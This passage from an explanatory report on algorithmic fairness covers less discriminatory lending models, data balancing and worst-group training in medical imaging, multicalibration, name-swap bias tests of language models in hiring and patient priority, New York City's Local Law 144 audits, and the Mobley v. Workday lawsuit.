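Drop-one analysis, which removes one variable at a time, explores only a few of these models. Banning variables that reveal too much about an applicant's group, as fair lending teams often do, can also reduce accuracy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes adjusting such variables instead. For example, a long credit history can reveal that an applicant is old, but a lender could cap the length used in the model and keep much of its power to predict risk.

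Sharma, who works for Upstart, also shows how a common-sense rule for finding such variables fails small groups. Suppose a lender flags a variable if one of its values makes an applicant 95% likely to belong to a group. If the group makes up half of applicants, its members must be 19 times as likely as others to have that value. If it makes up 3%, they must be about 614 times as likely. Requiring the same strength of evidence for both groups would lower the small group's cut-off to 37%. Sharma tested the approach on synthetic and public data, which can't show how it would affect real applicants.

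In a broader search, the lender retrains the model many times and picks the one with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough. Each run can use a different random sample of the data or process the data in a different order. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this a vertical search when every candidate is the same type of model. It also recommends a horizontal search, which compares different types, and uses mortgage lending as its example.

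A lender can use optimisation, rather than trial and error, to search directly for the model with the smallest gap in approval rates, subject to limits on its false positive and false negative rates. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a method of this kind that checks whether a better model exists and returns one if it does. For simple linear models, such a search can also show that no alternative meets the limits. On real consumer-finance datasets, Gillis and colleagues found that models could discriminate unnecessarily when used in common ways.

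In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for when a lender can stop searching, in response to critics who worry that a duty to search would never end. They quote a financial-services blog's complaint that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". If training another model costs *c*, and reducing the gap by one percentage point is worth *b*, the lender should stop when the expected reduction from one more model is less than *c*/*b*. For example, if another model costs $100 and each point is worth $10,000, the lender should stop when the expected reduction is less than 0.01 points.

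On public credit and housing data, the gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10, so this kind of search is practical for a lender. But under the rule the lender chooses *b*, and a lender that puts little value on a smaller gap can stop almost immediately. A fairer model may still exist after retraining reaches its limit. Hays and colleagues suggest that the lender then try different variables or data, which might achieve more. If every candidate model predicts default, none of these searches would find an overpriced loan.

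### Whether the gains last

The model with the smallest measured gap in approval rates may owe that result to chance. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and tests each on a fresh sample of 5,000 majority and 500 minority applicants. The measured gaps would typically be off by about two points, so the smallest of the 100 would be around five. The lender would appear to have halved the gap, but it would still be 10 points among new applicants. With only 50 minority applicants in each sample, the errors would be about three times as large.

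Testing the chosen model again on applicants whose records were not used in the search would reveal the problem, if the sample is large enough. Hays and colleagues' stopping rule accounts for such errors by setting an upper limit on the improvement that more searching is likely to bring. Regulators also have a limited number of records, so Liu and colleagues describe a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

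Hindsight also makes it hard for the law to define a less discriminatory alternative. Anyone who knows which past applicants repaid can almost always construct an equally accurate rule with a smaller gap between groups, but the lender could not have known that rule at the time. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) conclude that no purely numerical definition of an alternative will work and that courts need a standard of reasonableness. They still think lenders should search for alternatives, and argue that the mathematical and computational obstacles to finding one are weak.

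### Collecting more information about poorly documented applicants

*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) proposes a remedy for the missing information. The remedy, called *affirmative information*, is to gather extra data about applicants from a group with a lower average repayment rate, so that creditworthy members can show they are good risks.

Her argument starts from how a good predictor handles uncertainty. When it knows little about someone, it stays close to the average for similar people. Let *a* be a person's true ability to repay, with anyone above zero repaying, and let *μ* be the average for that person's group. If the score captures a share *γ* of the variation in ability, the average score of people with ability *a* is:

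(1 − *γ*)*μ* + *γa*

The lender doesn't need to know anyone's group for this to happen. Reich assumes only that the financial data reflect the difference between the groups' averages. Suppose the averages are 0 and −1:

| True ability | Group average 0, *γ* = 0.5 | Group average −1, *γ* = 0.5 | Group average −1, *γ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (would repay) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| −2 (would default) | −1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

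With a cut-off of 0.25, a typical good borrower in the first group gets a loan, but an equally good borrower in the second group does not. With better data about the second group, that borrower gets a loan too, and the group's weakest applicants get lower scores.

Reich proves that, when groups have different repayment rates and predictions are imperfect, good borrowers in the group with the lower rate can have an equal chance of approval only if either the group's share of approvals exceeds its share of good borrowers or the lender's decisions about the group are more accurate. Affirmative action raises the group's share of approvals by lowering its cut-off, while affirmative information makes decisions about the group more accurate.

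Reich compared the two using a US Census survey that asked people whether they had paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills. About 93% of those with education beyond high school had paid, and 89% of the others. A basic model used only income, assets and debt from two years earlier. For the less-educated group, she then added many more survey answers, which reduced the model's mean squared error from 0.098 to 0.092.

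At any given cut-off, affirmative action usually helped good borrowers in the less-educated group more than affirmative information did. But lenders would probably respond to affirmative action by raising their cut-offs for everyone. Once Reich allowed for that response, affirmative information got more of these borrowers approved, unless wrongly approving a defaulter cost the lender very little. It also left approvals for good borrowers in the more-educated group almost unchanged, whereas affirmative action reduced them. The experiment involved no actual loans and defined its groups by education, so it can't show how the policy would work for race.

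Applicants lose privacy by supplying the extra data. Reich's richer model used answers about food security, family structure and participation in social programmes. Less-educated applicants would have to disclose whether they had enough to eat, while others would have to disclose only their finances. Some of those who disclosed more would receive a lower score as a result. When lenders approve nearly everyone, better data can push more people below the cut-off than above it, including some who would have repaid.

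Less intrusive data may help, such as a record of on-time rent payments for someone with no loans. Kumar and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission recognised in 2016 that such data could help, but also that several senators objected to Upstart's use of educational data because they feared it would lead to discrimination against minorities. Extra data also don't always improve predictions where they are needed, as the payday-loan records showed.

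Blattner and Nelson suggest that people may need more opportunities to build a credit history. Someone refused a loan today has less credit history to show the next lender, which makes another refusal more likely. Small starter loans could break that cycle for people who repay them, but those who default would end up with worse records.

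## Experiments: changing who is in the training data, and changing the applicant's identity

Reweighting the data did little for the minority borrowers in Blattner and Nelson's study, but many groups are far smaller than theirs. A model may perform poorly for a small group because the training data includes too few of its members, because the group's labels are wrong, or because identity itself changes the model's output. These causes are hard to separate in ordinary records, but experimenters can change one at a time.

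### Why an average hides a small group

Suppose a group makes up 5% of 10,000 people, and a developer has to choose between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for the majority | 5% | 7% |
| Error rate for the minority | 30% | 10% |
| Average error rate | 6.25% | 7.15% |
| Majority members misjudged | 475 of 9,500 | 665 of 9,500 |
| Minority members misjudged | 150 of 500 | 50 of 500 |

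A developer who compares average error rates will pick model A. It makes 90 fewer mistakes in total, which is an advantage if every mistake does the same harm, but a minority member is six times as likely as anyone else to suffer one. The choice also depends on the minority's share of the population. If that share were more than an eleventh, model B would have the lower average error rate, even though neither model had changed.

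The developer may not know about the 30%. If a model misjudges 8 of the 40 minority members in a test, the measured error rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 32%. With 400 minority members and the same error rate, it would run from roughly 16% to 24%. Measuring a false negative rate takes still more data, because it counts only people who have the outcome. If 10% of patients have a disease and the group is 5% of all patients, a test set needs 8,000 patients to include 400 members of the group, 40 of them sick.

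### Training on one sex and testing on the other

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They varied women's share of the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, and kept the number of cases of each disease the same for both sexes. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

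Models trained only on X-rays from one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the images came from one sex, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Balancing the data did not appear to reduce performance for either sex, since models did not do significantly better on one sex when trained only on its images. The main pattern held for three types of neural network and in a second collection of X-rays, CheXpert.

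But imbalance doesn't explain the whole gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with one image per patient, because one patient could have as many as 184. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, models did better on men in the NIH images even after training only on women. In CheXpert the pattern reversed. Cropping the images to remove the breasts, which can obscure the lungs, didn't close the gap. A large gap appeared only when the researchers tested models on NIH images, whichever collection the models were trained on.

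*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) suggests a possible reason. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. In the NIH data, 49.5% of men with the condition had a drain, a larger share than among women, so a model that recognises the tube could detect the condition more often in men. In CheXpert, drains were about equally common in men and women with the condition. Among people without it, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one, so such a model could wrongly diagnose men more often. A model that relies on drains detects treatment, so it will be least useful to patients still waiting for a diagnosis.

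Weng and colleagues also found signs of widespread label errors. They cite an observation that labelling software could record a radiologist's "no change from previous" as "no finding", so a patient who was still ill would be labelled healthy. Collecting more images of women and labelling them with the same software would add more of these errors.

### How much data to collect from each group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled the error for a group *g* as a sum of three parts:

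error ≈ *σ*² / *n*_g^*p* + *τ*² / *n*^*q* + *δ*

Here *n*_g is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the total number. The first part shrinks only with more examples from the group, the second shrinks with more examples from anyone, and the third remains however much data is added.

If the groups differ only in size, the average error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(*p* + 1). With *p* = 1, a group that makes up 5% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data. This is because an additional example reduces error more for a group with few examples than for one with many. Even a developer who cares only about average error therefore has a reason to oversample small groups.

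Rolf and colleagues then varied the mix of groups in five datasets, including photographs of skin lesions, book reviews and census records, while keeping the size of each training set fixed. Average error changed little across a wide middle range of mixes, but the error for each group could change considerably. A developer can therefore often reduce one group's error without raising the average much. Average error did rise at the extremes. For skin lesions, it rose when people aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the training data.

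The formula is a less reliable guide to how much data to collect. The researchers drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to estimate which mix of two genres in a new training set of 40,000 would minimise the higher of the two genres' errors. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

### When a better mix makes no difference

More data from a group helps only if the group differs in ways that matter for the prediction. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with red and green handwritten digits. A model that sorts odd digits from even ones does about equally well on red digits whether or not it has trained on them, but its accuracy on high digits falls sharply if it has trained mostly on low ones.

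One proposed test compares how a trained model represents each group internally. Let *ε* be the total variation distance between the representations of two groups with the same label, meaning the largest difference in how often any given pattern occurs in them. If developers retrain only the model's final layer, changing the mix of groups in the training data can change its accuracy for either group by at most 2*ε*, plus any change in overall accuracy. If *ε* is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, the limit is 4 percentage points.

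In tests on two radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect. Balancing by imaging procedure or camera view raised accuracy for the groups by about 3 points. These results need not contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, who retrained the whole network. Alloula and colleagues also found much stronger effects when they retrained the whole network, in some cases ten times as large. They caution that comparing white patients with everyone else can miss differences between smaller ethnic groups.

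Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared the effects of missing people and wrong labels. In seven datasets, they removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data. Separately, they kept the group but changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged and measured how much more often the model missed members of the disadvantaged group who had the favourable outcome. The table gives this gap in percentage points for five of their eight comparisons.

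| Data | Disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays | Women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions | People with very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment | People who are not white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Reoffending | Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

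Removing the group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, the first two in the table. Wrong labels did more damage, especially where other inputs revealed the group. A model could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly, so it could learn the false pattern for women alone. The employment data contained much weaker clues to race, so the wrong labels affected predictions for both groups.

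Changing every favourable label is an extreme test, and there is no natural way to decide how many wrong labels are equivalent to one missing person. The 20% column is more realistic and shows smaller effects. Ceccon and colleagues also say that when 20% of the labels are wrong, leaving the group out of training can be better than including it. Their averages support this in six of the eight comparisons, but most of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

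They recommend using scarce, well-labelled records from a small group mainly for testing, which would also narrow the wide intervals described above. This is sensible when the group is like others in the ways that matter for prediction. When it isn't, as with the X-ray models trained on images from only one sex, the developer needs some of those records for training too.

### Borrowing patients from another hospital

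A hospital with few patients from a group may have to borrow data from elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from each of 12 US hospitals, then added data from 1,000 patients at another. At one hospital, data from any of the others improved accuracy for white and Black patients but nearly always reduced it for patients whose recorded race was "Other". On average, the best choice of extra data raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

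The best predictor of a group's benefit from the added data was whether that data brought the share of the group that the model flagged closer to the share that had the outcome. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that flags 20% of a group in which 10% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. The number of patients added from the group did not predict the benefit, and neither did the group's share of the added data or the similarity of the two hospitals' patients.

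Some of the unpredictability may also be noise. In a second dataset, adding emergency patients to the training data of a model for urgent admissions appeared to reduce accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points. But only 17 of the urgent admissions were Black patients, so one changed prediction would shift their accuracy by about 6 points.

A developer who finds a gap should therefore check a sample of the group's labels before collecting more records. More data from the same setting is likely to help if the labels are sound, the group is scarce, and the same inputs mean something different for its members. But if the labels are systematically wrong, training on more of them will make the model repeat the same mistake with greater confidence.

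### Training for the worst-served group

A developer who can't collect more data can change what the training procedure minimises. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or worst-group training, replaces the average loss with the highest average loss of any group. A common version works as follows:

1. Calculate the model's average loss for each group.
2. Give more weight to the group with the highest loss.
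3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.
4. Repeat until no adjustment lowers the highest loss.

With error rates as the loss, this rule would choose model B in the first table, because model B's worst error rate is 10% and model A's is 30%. The rule considers only the worst figure, so it would rate model B no higher than a model that misjudged 10% of both groups. When one group's outcomes are inherently harder to predict, as with borrowers who have thin credit files, the rule may also reduce accuracy for everyone else in return for tiny gains in that group.

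In the image experiments by Rolf and colleagues, worst-group training reduced group errors more than reweighting the data did. Both methods helped most when a group was nearly absent from the training data, and much less when the mix was already good. Neither method adds information. To give a 5% group the same total weight as everyone else combined, the developer has to count each member 19 times, and the model may memorise the quirks of a few people. Reweighting made predictions of book ratings worse.

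Worst-group training requires group membership for the training records, which lenders often lack, but not for new applicants. One alternative is to minimise the loss for the worst-predicted tenth of the training data, whoever they are, which gives some protection to any group of at least that size. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, warn that the people such methods find may simply be outliers or misclassified cases. If the records wrongly list a good borrower as a defaulter, that borrower will look like a badly predicted case, and training will put extra weight on reproducing the mistake. Developers can also infer group membership, but this risks distorting the gap between groups, as it does when lenders estimate race from names and addresses.

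Overlapping groups cause a different difficulty. Separating every combination of five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands would create 40 groups, many with too few people to estimate the loss reliably. According to the survey, protecting too many groups at once can also substantially reduce a model's performance.

### Calibrating for overlapping groups

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets one person belong to several groups. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups can overlap. Suppose a lender gives 400 applicants a default risk of 20%, and they turn out as follows:

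| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 10 of 100 default | 30 of 100 default | 20% |
| 50 or over | 30 of 100 default | 10 of 100 default | 20% |
| All ages | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The scores are calibrated by sex and by age, but they understate the risk for older women and overstate it for older men. The lender would refuse some of those men for a risk they don't pose. Multicalibration fixes this if the list includes the combinations:

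1. For each group and each band of scores, compare the average score with the share who had the outcome.
2. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, move the scores of that group's members in that band by the difference.
3. Check every group again, because the change may have upset the calibration of a group that overlaps with it.
4. Stop when all the differences are within the tolerance.

The procedure can't go on forever. If a correction moves the scores of a share *w* of the population by *d*, the mean squared error on the data used for the correction falls by *wd*². Moving the scores of 1% of people by 5 percentage points reduces the error by 0.000025, and an error that starts below 1 can only fall by that much a limited number of times.

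Applying multicalibration requires knowing which groups a new applicant belongs to, since the correction depends on them. A lender that can't use race can define the groups by inputs it may use, such as renters with short credit histories. That protects a racial group only as far as those inputs identify its members. The groups must also be large enough to estimate the correction reliably. In a group of 40 people with a measured rate of 20%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so a 10-point correction could easily be fitted to noise.

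Even good calibration doesn't correct a biased label, and ordinary calibration can backfire when data are scarce. Tan and colleagues adjusted each model's scores using data from 200 patients held back from training. The worst choice of extra training data reduced accuracy for patients in the "Other" category by 3.4 points before the adjustment and by 13.0 points after it.

### Changing only the name

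A company that buys a language model usually can't control its training data, but it can experiment by changing the applications it gives the model. In a paired test, researchers give a model copies of the same résumé, loan file or patient record that differ only in a name or another sign of identity. If the answers differ consistently, that sign is the cause. Economists test employers the same way, as Kline and his co-authors did with their fictitious applications.

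In an early test of résumé screening, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers and can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured female-associated names in 11.1% of cases, according to the review of earlier work in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). More recent studies ask chat models to make a decision rather than only match texts.

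Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they made four pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model was asked whether to invite each of the 48,048 candidates to a phone interview, and answered yes or no. A separate test of 13 models compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs. The table shows the gap in invitation rates for six models.

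| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 points in favour of white names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 points in favour of Black names | 0.18 points in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 points in favour of Black names | Not significant |
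| GPT-5.4 mini | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favoured white names or men. Gao and colleagues suggest that later alignment training reversed the gap, but they didn't test this, and one old model is weak evidence for a trend across model generations.

The average gap can also be small when many individual decisions change. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names. It gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. These figures imply that it chose the Black candidate in about 2,180 of those pairs and the white candidate in about 1,460. A model could give otherwise identical candidates different answers just as often and have no average gap, if the differences favoured each group equally.

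### Why paired tests disagree

Keita and colleagues got a different result for gender. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and prompted five models to estimate a salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. For every model in both roles, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

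Much of the conflict between studies may come from differences in what they asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both hiring and pay, using identical résumés with different names. The models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar a man would get. A company that tested only hiring decisions could conclude that its model favoured women and miss the pay gap.

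Studies also signal identity in different ways. Keita and colleagues changed descriptions as well as names, using words such as "empathetic" in the female versions and "decisive" in the male versions, because people often describe women and men this way. To separate the effects, they swapped the descriptions independently of the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. The male-coded descriptions raised salary estimates in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. A test that changes only names would miss the rest of the gap, but it would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of gender itself.

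A model may not recognise the intended identity, either. In a check of 504 versions, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions 8%. The models' failure to detect the cue could partly explain a small gap for Native American applicants.

Context can matter even more. The review by Keita and colleagues cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic hiring details produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps. In another study in the review, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Averaging the scores separately by race and by gender could hide this pattern.

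*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) shows how the test set-up can change the result for patients. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, which of two patients should have priority for treatment. In one scenario, treatment had an 85% chance of success for patient A and 82.5% for patient B, and each would gain about 20 years of healthy life if it worked. They then added a contrasting detail, such as "Person A is male. Person B is female."

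In one set-up, each model's earlier answer was included in the conversation when it answered again. In the other, the model received the longer description in a new conversation. Across eight attributes and four models, the measured effect of the detail differed significantly between the set-ups in 16 of 32 comparisons, compared with about two expected by chance. Including the earlier answer moved more priority towards patient B in 11 of these and less in five. A hospital should therefore test a model in the same kind of conversation that staff will use. Gibson and colleagues ran each test only 20 times, and an extra sentence about sex may itself prompt a model to treat sex as relevant.

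### Harms that a paired test cannot register

A paired test keeps everything except identity the same, so it misses harm that comes from real differences between applicants' files. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year and accepts everyone else. Changing the name never changes the decision, so the test finds no gap. If 30% of female applicants and 5% of male applicants have had such a break, the model accepts 70% of the women and 95% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.74. A lender's model that refuses everyone with a thin credit file would pass for the same reason, although minority applicants are more likely to have one.

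The test also has no recorded outcomes, so it measures consistency, not correctness. A model that rejected every suitable candidate would pass as long as it did so under both names. The test also wouldn't show whether a model rejects the same person at every company that uses it, which the pymetrics records could show.

A yes-or-no test will also miss harms of representation, but researchers can look for them in a paired test by comparing what the model writes as well. When Keita and colleagues asked for short recommendations, the models used more words about warmth and fewer about assertiveness for the female versions. Much of the difference arose because the models repeated adjectives that the researchers had put in the résumés. A real recommendation could pass on a stereotype in the same way, by repeating how a previous employer described the applicant.

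## Court cases and required audits: the errors the law makes firms count

Companies usually choose whether to run a paired test and what to do with the result. But New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to have them audited every year and publish the figures. Elsewhere in the US, much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. Published audits show which comparisons a firm made, and court records show what each side alleged and what a judge allowed to proceed. Neither can show how often a tool rejects suitable people, because nobody has to find out whether a rejected applicant could have done the job.

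### The calculation New York City requires

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 of 2021 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate. If it produces scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants.

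The notice includes a worked example of a tool that screens résumés. These are five of its 14 combined categories:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.83 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

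An audit by sex alone would have found almost no disparity, since the ratio for all women was 0.98. The combined categories show larger gaps, but some of these categories contain very few people. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, that group's ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90.

### What the calculation leaves out

An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the example, the auditor could omit it for three of the 14 combined categories, including Native American women. The auditor must still publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for these categories, so readers could calculate the missing ratios themselves. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small to measure. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a category of 1,900 people would fall below the limit despite being large enough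 for a precise estimate.

The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. An employer can therefore comply fully without calculating anything about age or disability.

Comparing how many people in each group score above the median can also miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from the first group, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. The audit of a scoring tool doesn't have to include the interview ratio.

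The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. In another example in the notice, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor calculates how many people in each category score above the median, but nobody has to show that culture fit is related to job performance.

The required audits leave out people who never applied. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the law does not apply when an employer uses software to search a bank of résumés or invite applications. If that software never suggests older women to recruiters, their exclusion does not lower any selection rate.

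Local Law 144 allows an employer to keep using a tool regardless of the audit's results. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the city refers discrimination complaints to its human rights commission. The employer is responsible for getting an audit, even when a vendor built the tool and holds the data.

### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

In late 2023, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites and job listings for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). After checking the students' results, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

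The other employers may not have broken the law, because Local Law 144 applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers used the same model, and only one gave it more weight than any other factor, the other might not need an audit. Outsiders cannot see those weights, so they cannot tell whether an employer with no audit has no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover it, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this *null compliance*. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

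Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result private. Publishing it could help someone sue them, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The employers the students checked published 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. If firms with bad results tend to withhold them, these ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

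*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered a larger set of 116 audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published by November 2024, and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an audit with many ratios is more likely to include a low one. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8 (nine in 386), about 38% of audits would contain at least one.

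### What the published audits contain

Many of the audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. Employers may rely on data pooled from several companies, even if those companies used the tool for different kinds of jobs. As the pymetrics records showed, pooling can hide a large gap in one position. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of audits. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses, which the pooling rule may permit. Applicants to these companies can't tell how the tool treats applicants there.

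When an employer has too little data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. One audit used a random-number function to generate scores for imaginary applicants. Such an audit cannot reveal any real gap the tool produces between groups, because the scores don't come from the tool. Only 16% of the audit reports used test data.

Many audits got even the simple task of calculating impact ratios wrong. By definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

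Missing applicant data is a bigger problem. In 83% of audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several they far outnumbered everyone else. The city forbids auditors to infer race from names or addresses, a method lenders use. The ban avoids the distortions of such estimates but leaves everyone who did not answer out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much people with no recorded sex or race could change the ratios. In the city's résumé example, 170 of 390 Black applicants were selected, a ratio of 0.84, and another 250 people had no recorded sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool selected none of them, the rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640 and the ratio 0.51. If all 250 were Black and it selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.27. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that assigning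 every unknown person to one group is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%.

### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The city had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department.

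In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt write that the 17 problems concerned the quality and data of the audits, the independence of the auditors, and whether employers had posted results properly. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out Local Law 144 audits. The problems were potential breaches of the city's requirements, so they do not show that 17 tools discriminated. An audit could meet every requirement and still have all the gaps described above.

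The city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate all the potential violations, find out why it received so few complaints, or set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, although applicants seldom know that a tool rejected them.

Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money and a data analysis division. Levine used to lead consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, but does not describe any case the department has brought over such a tool.

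### Mobley v. Workday

A major US lawsuit over hiring software is largely about age, which Local Law 144 does not cover. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

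Workday replied that it only sells software and that the federal laws cover employers. Judge Rita Lin rejected that defence in July 2024. Lin (2024) explained in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* that those laws define an employer to include its agents, and that an employer cannot avoid liability by handing its hiring functions to someone else. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated screening to Workday, so his disparate impact claims could proceed. Lin dismissed his claims that Workday discriminated on purpose and rejected his argument that it was an employment agency. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling means that a vendor can be liable but does not decide whether Workday is.

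In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim. She described the central question as "whether that system has a disparate impact on applicants over forty," as quoted in MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025). She thought the same evidence could answer it for everyone, even if employers gave the recommendations different weight. The decision was preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley had to meet as a low bar.

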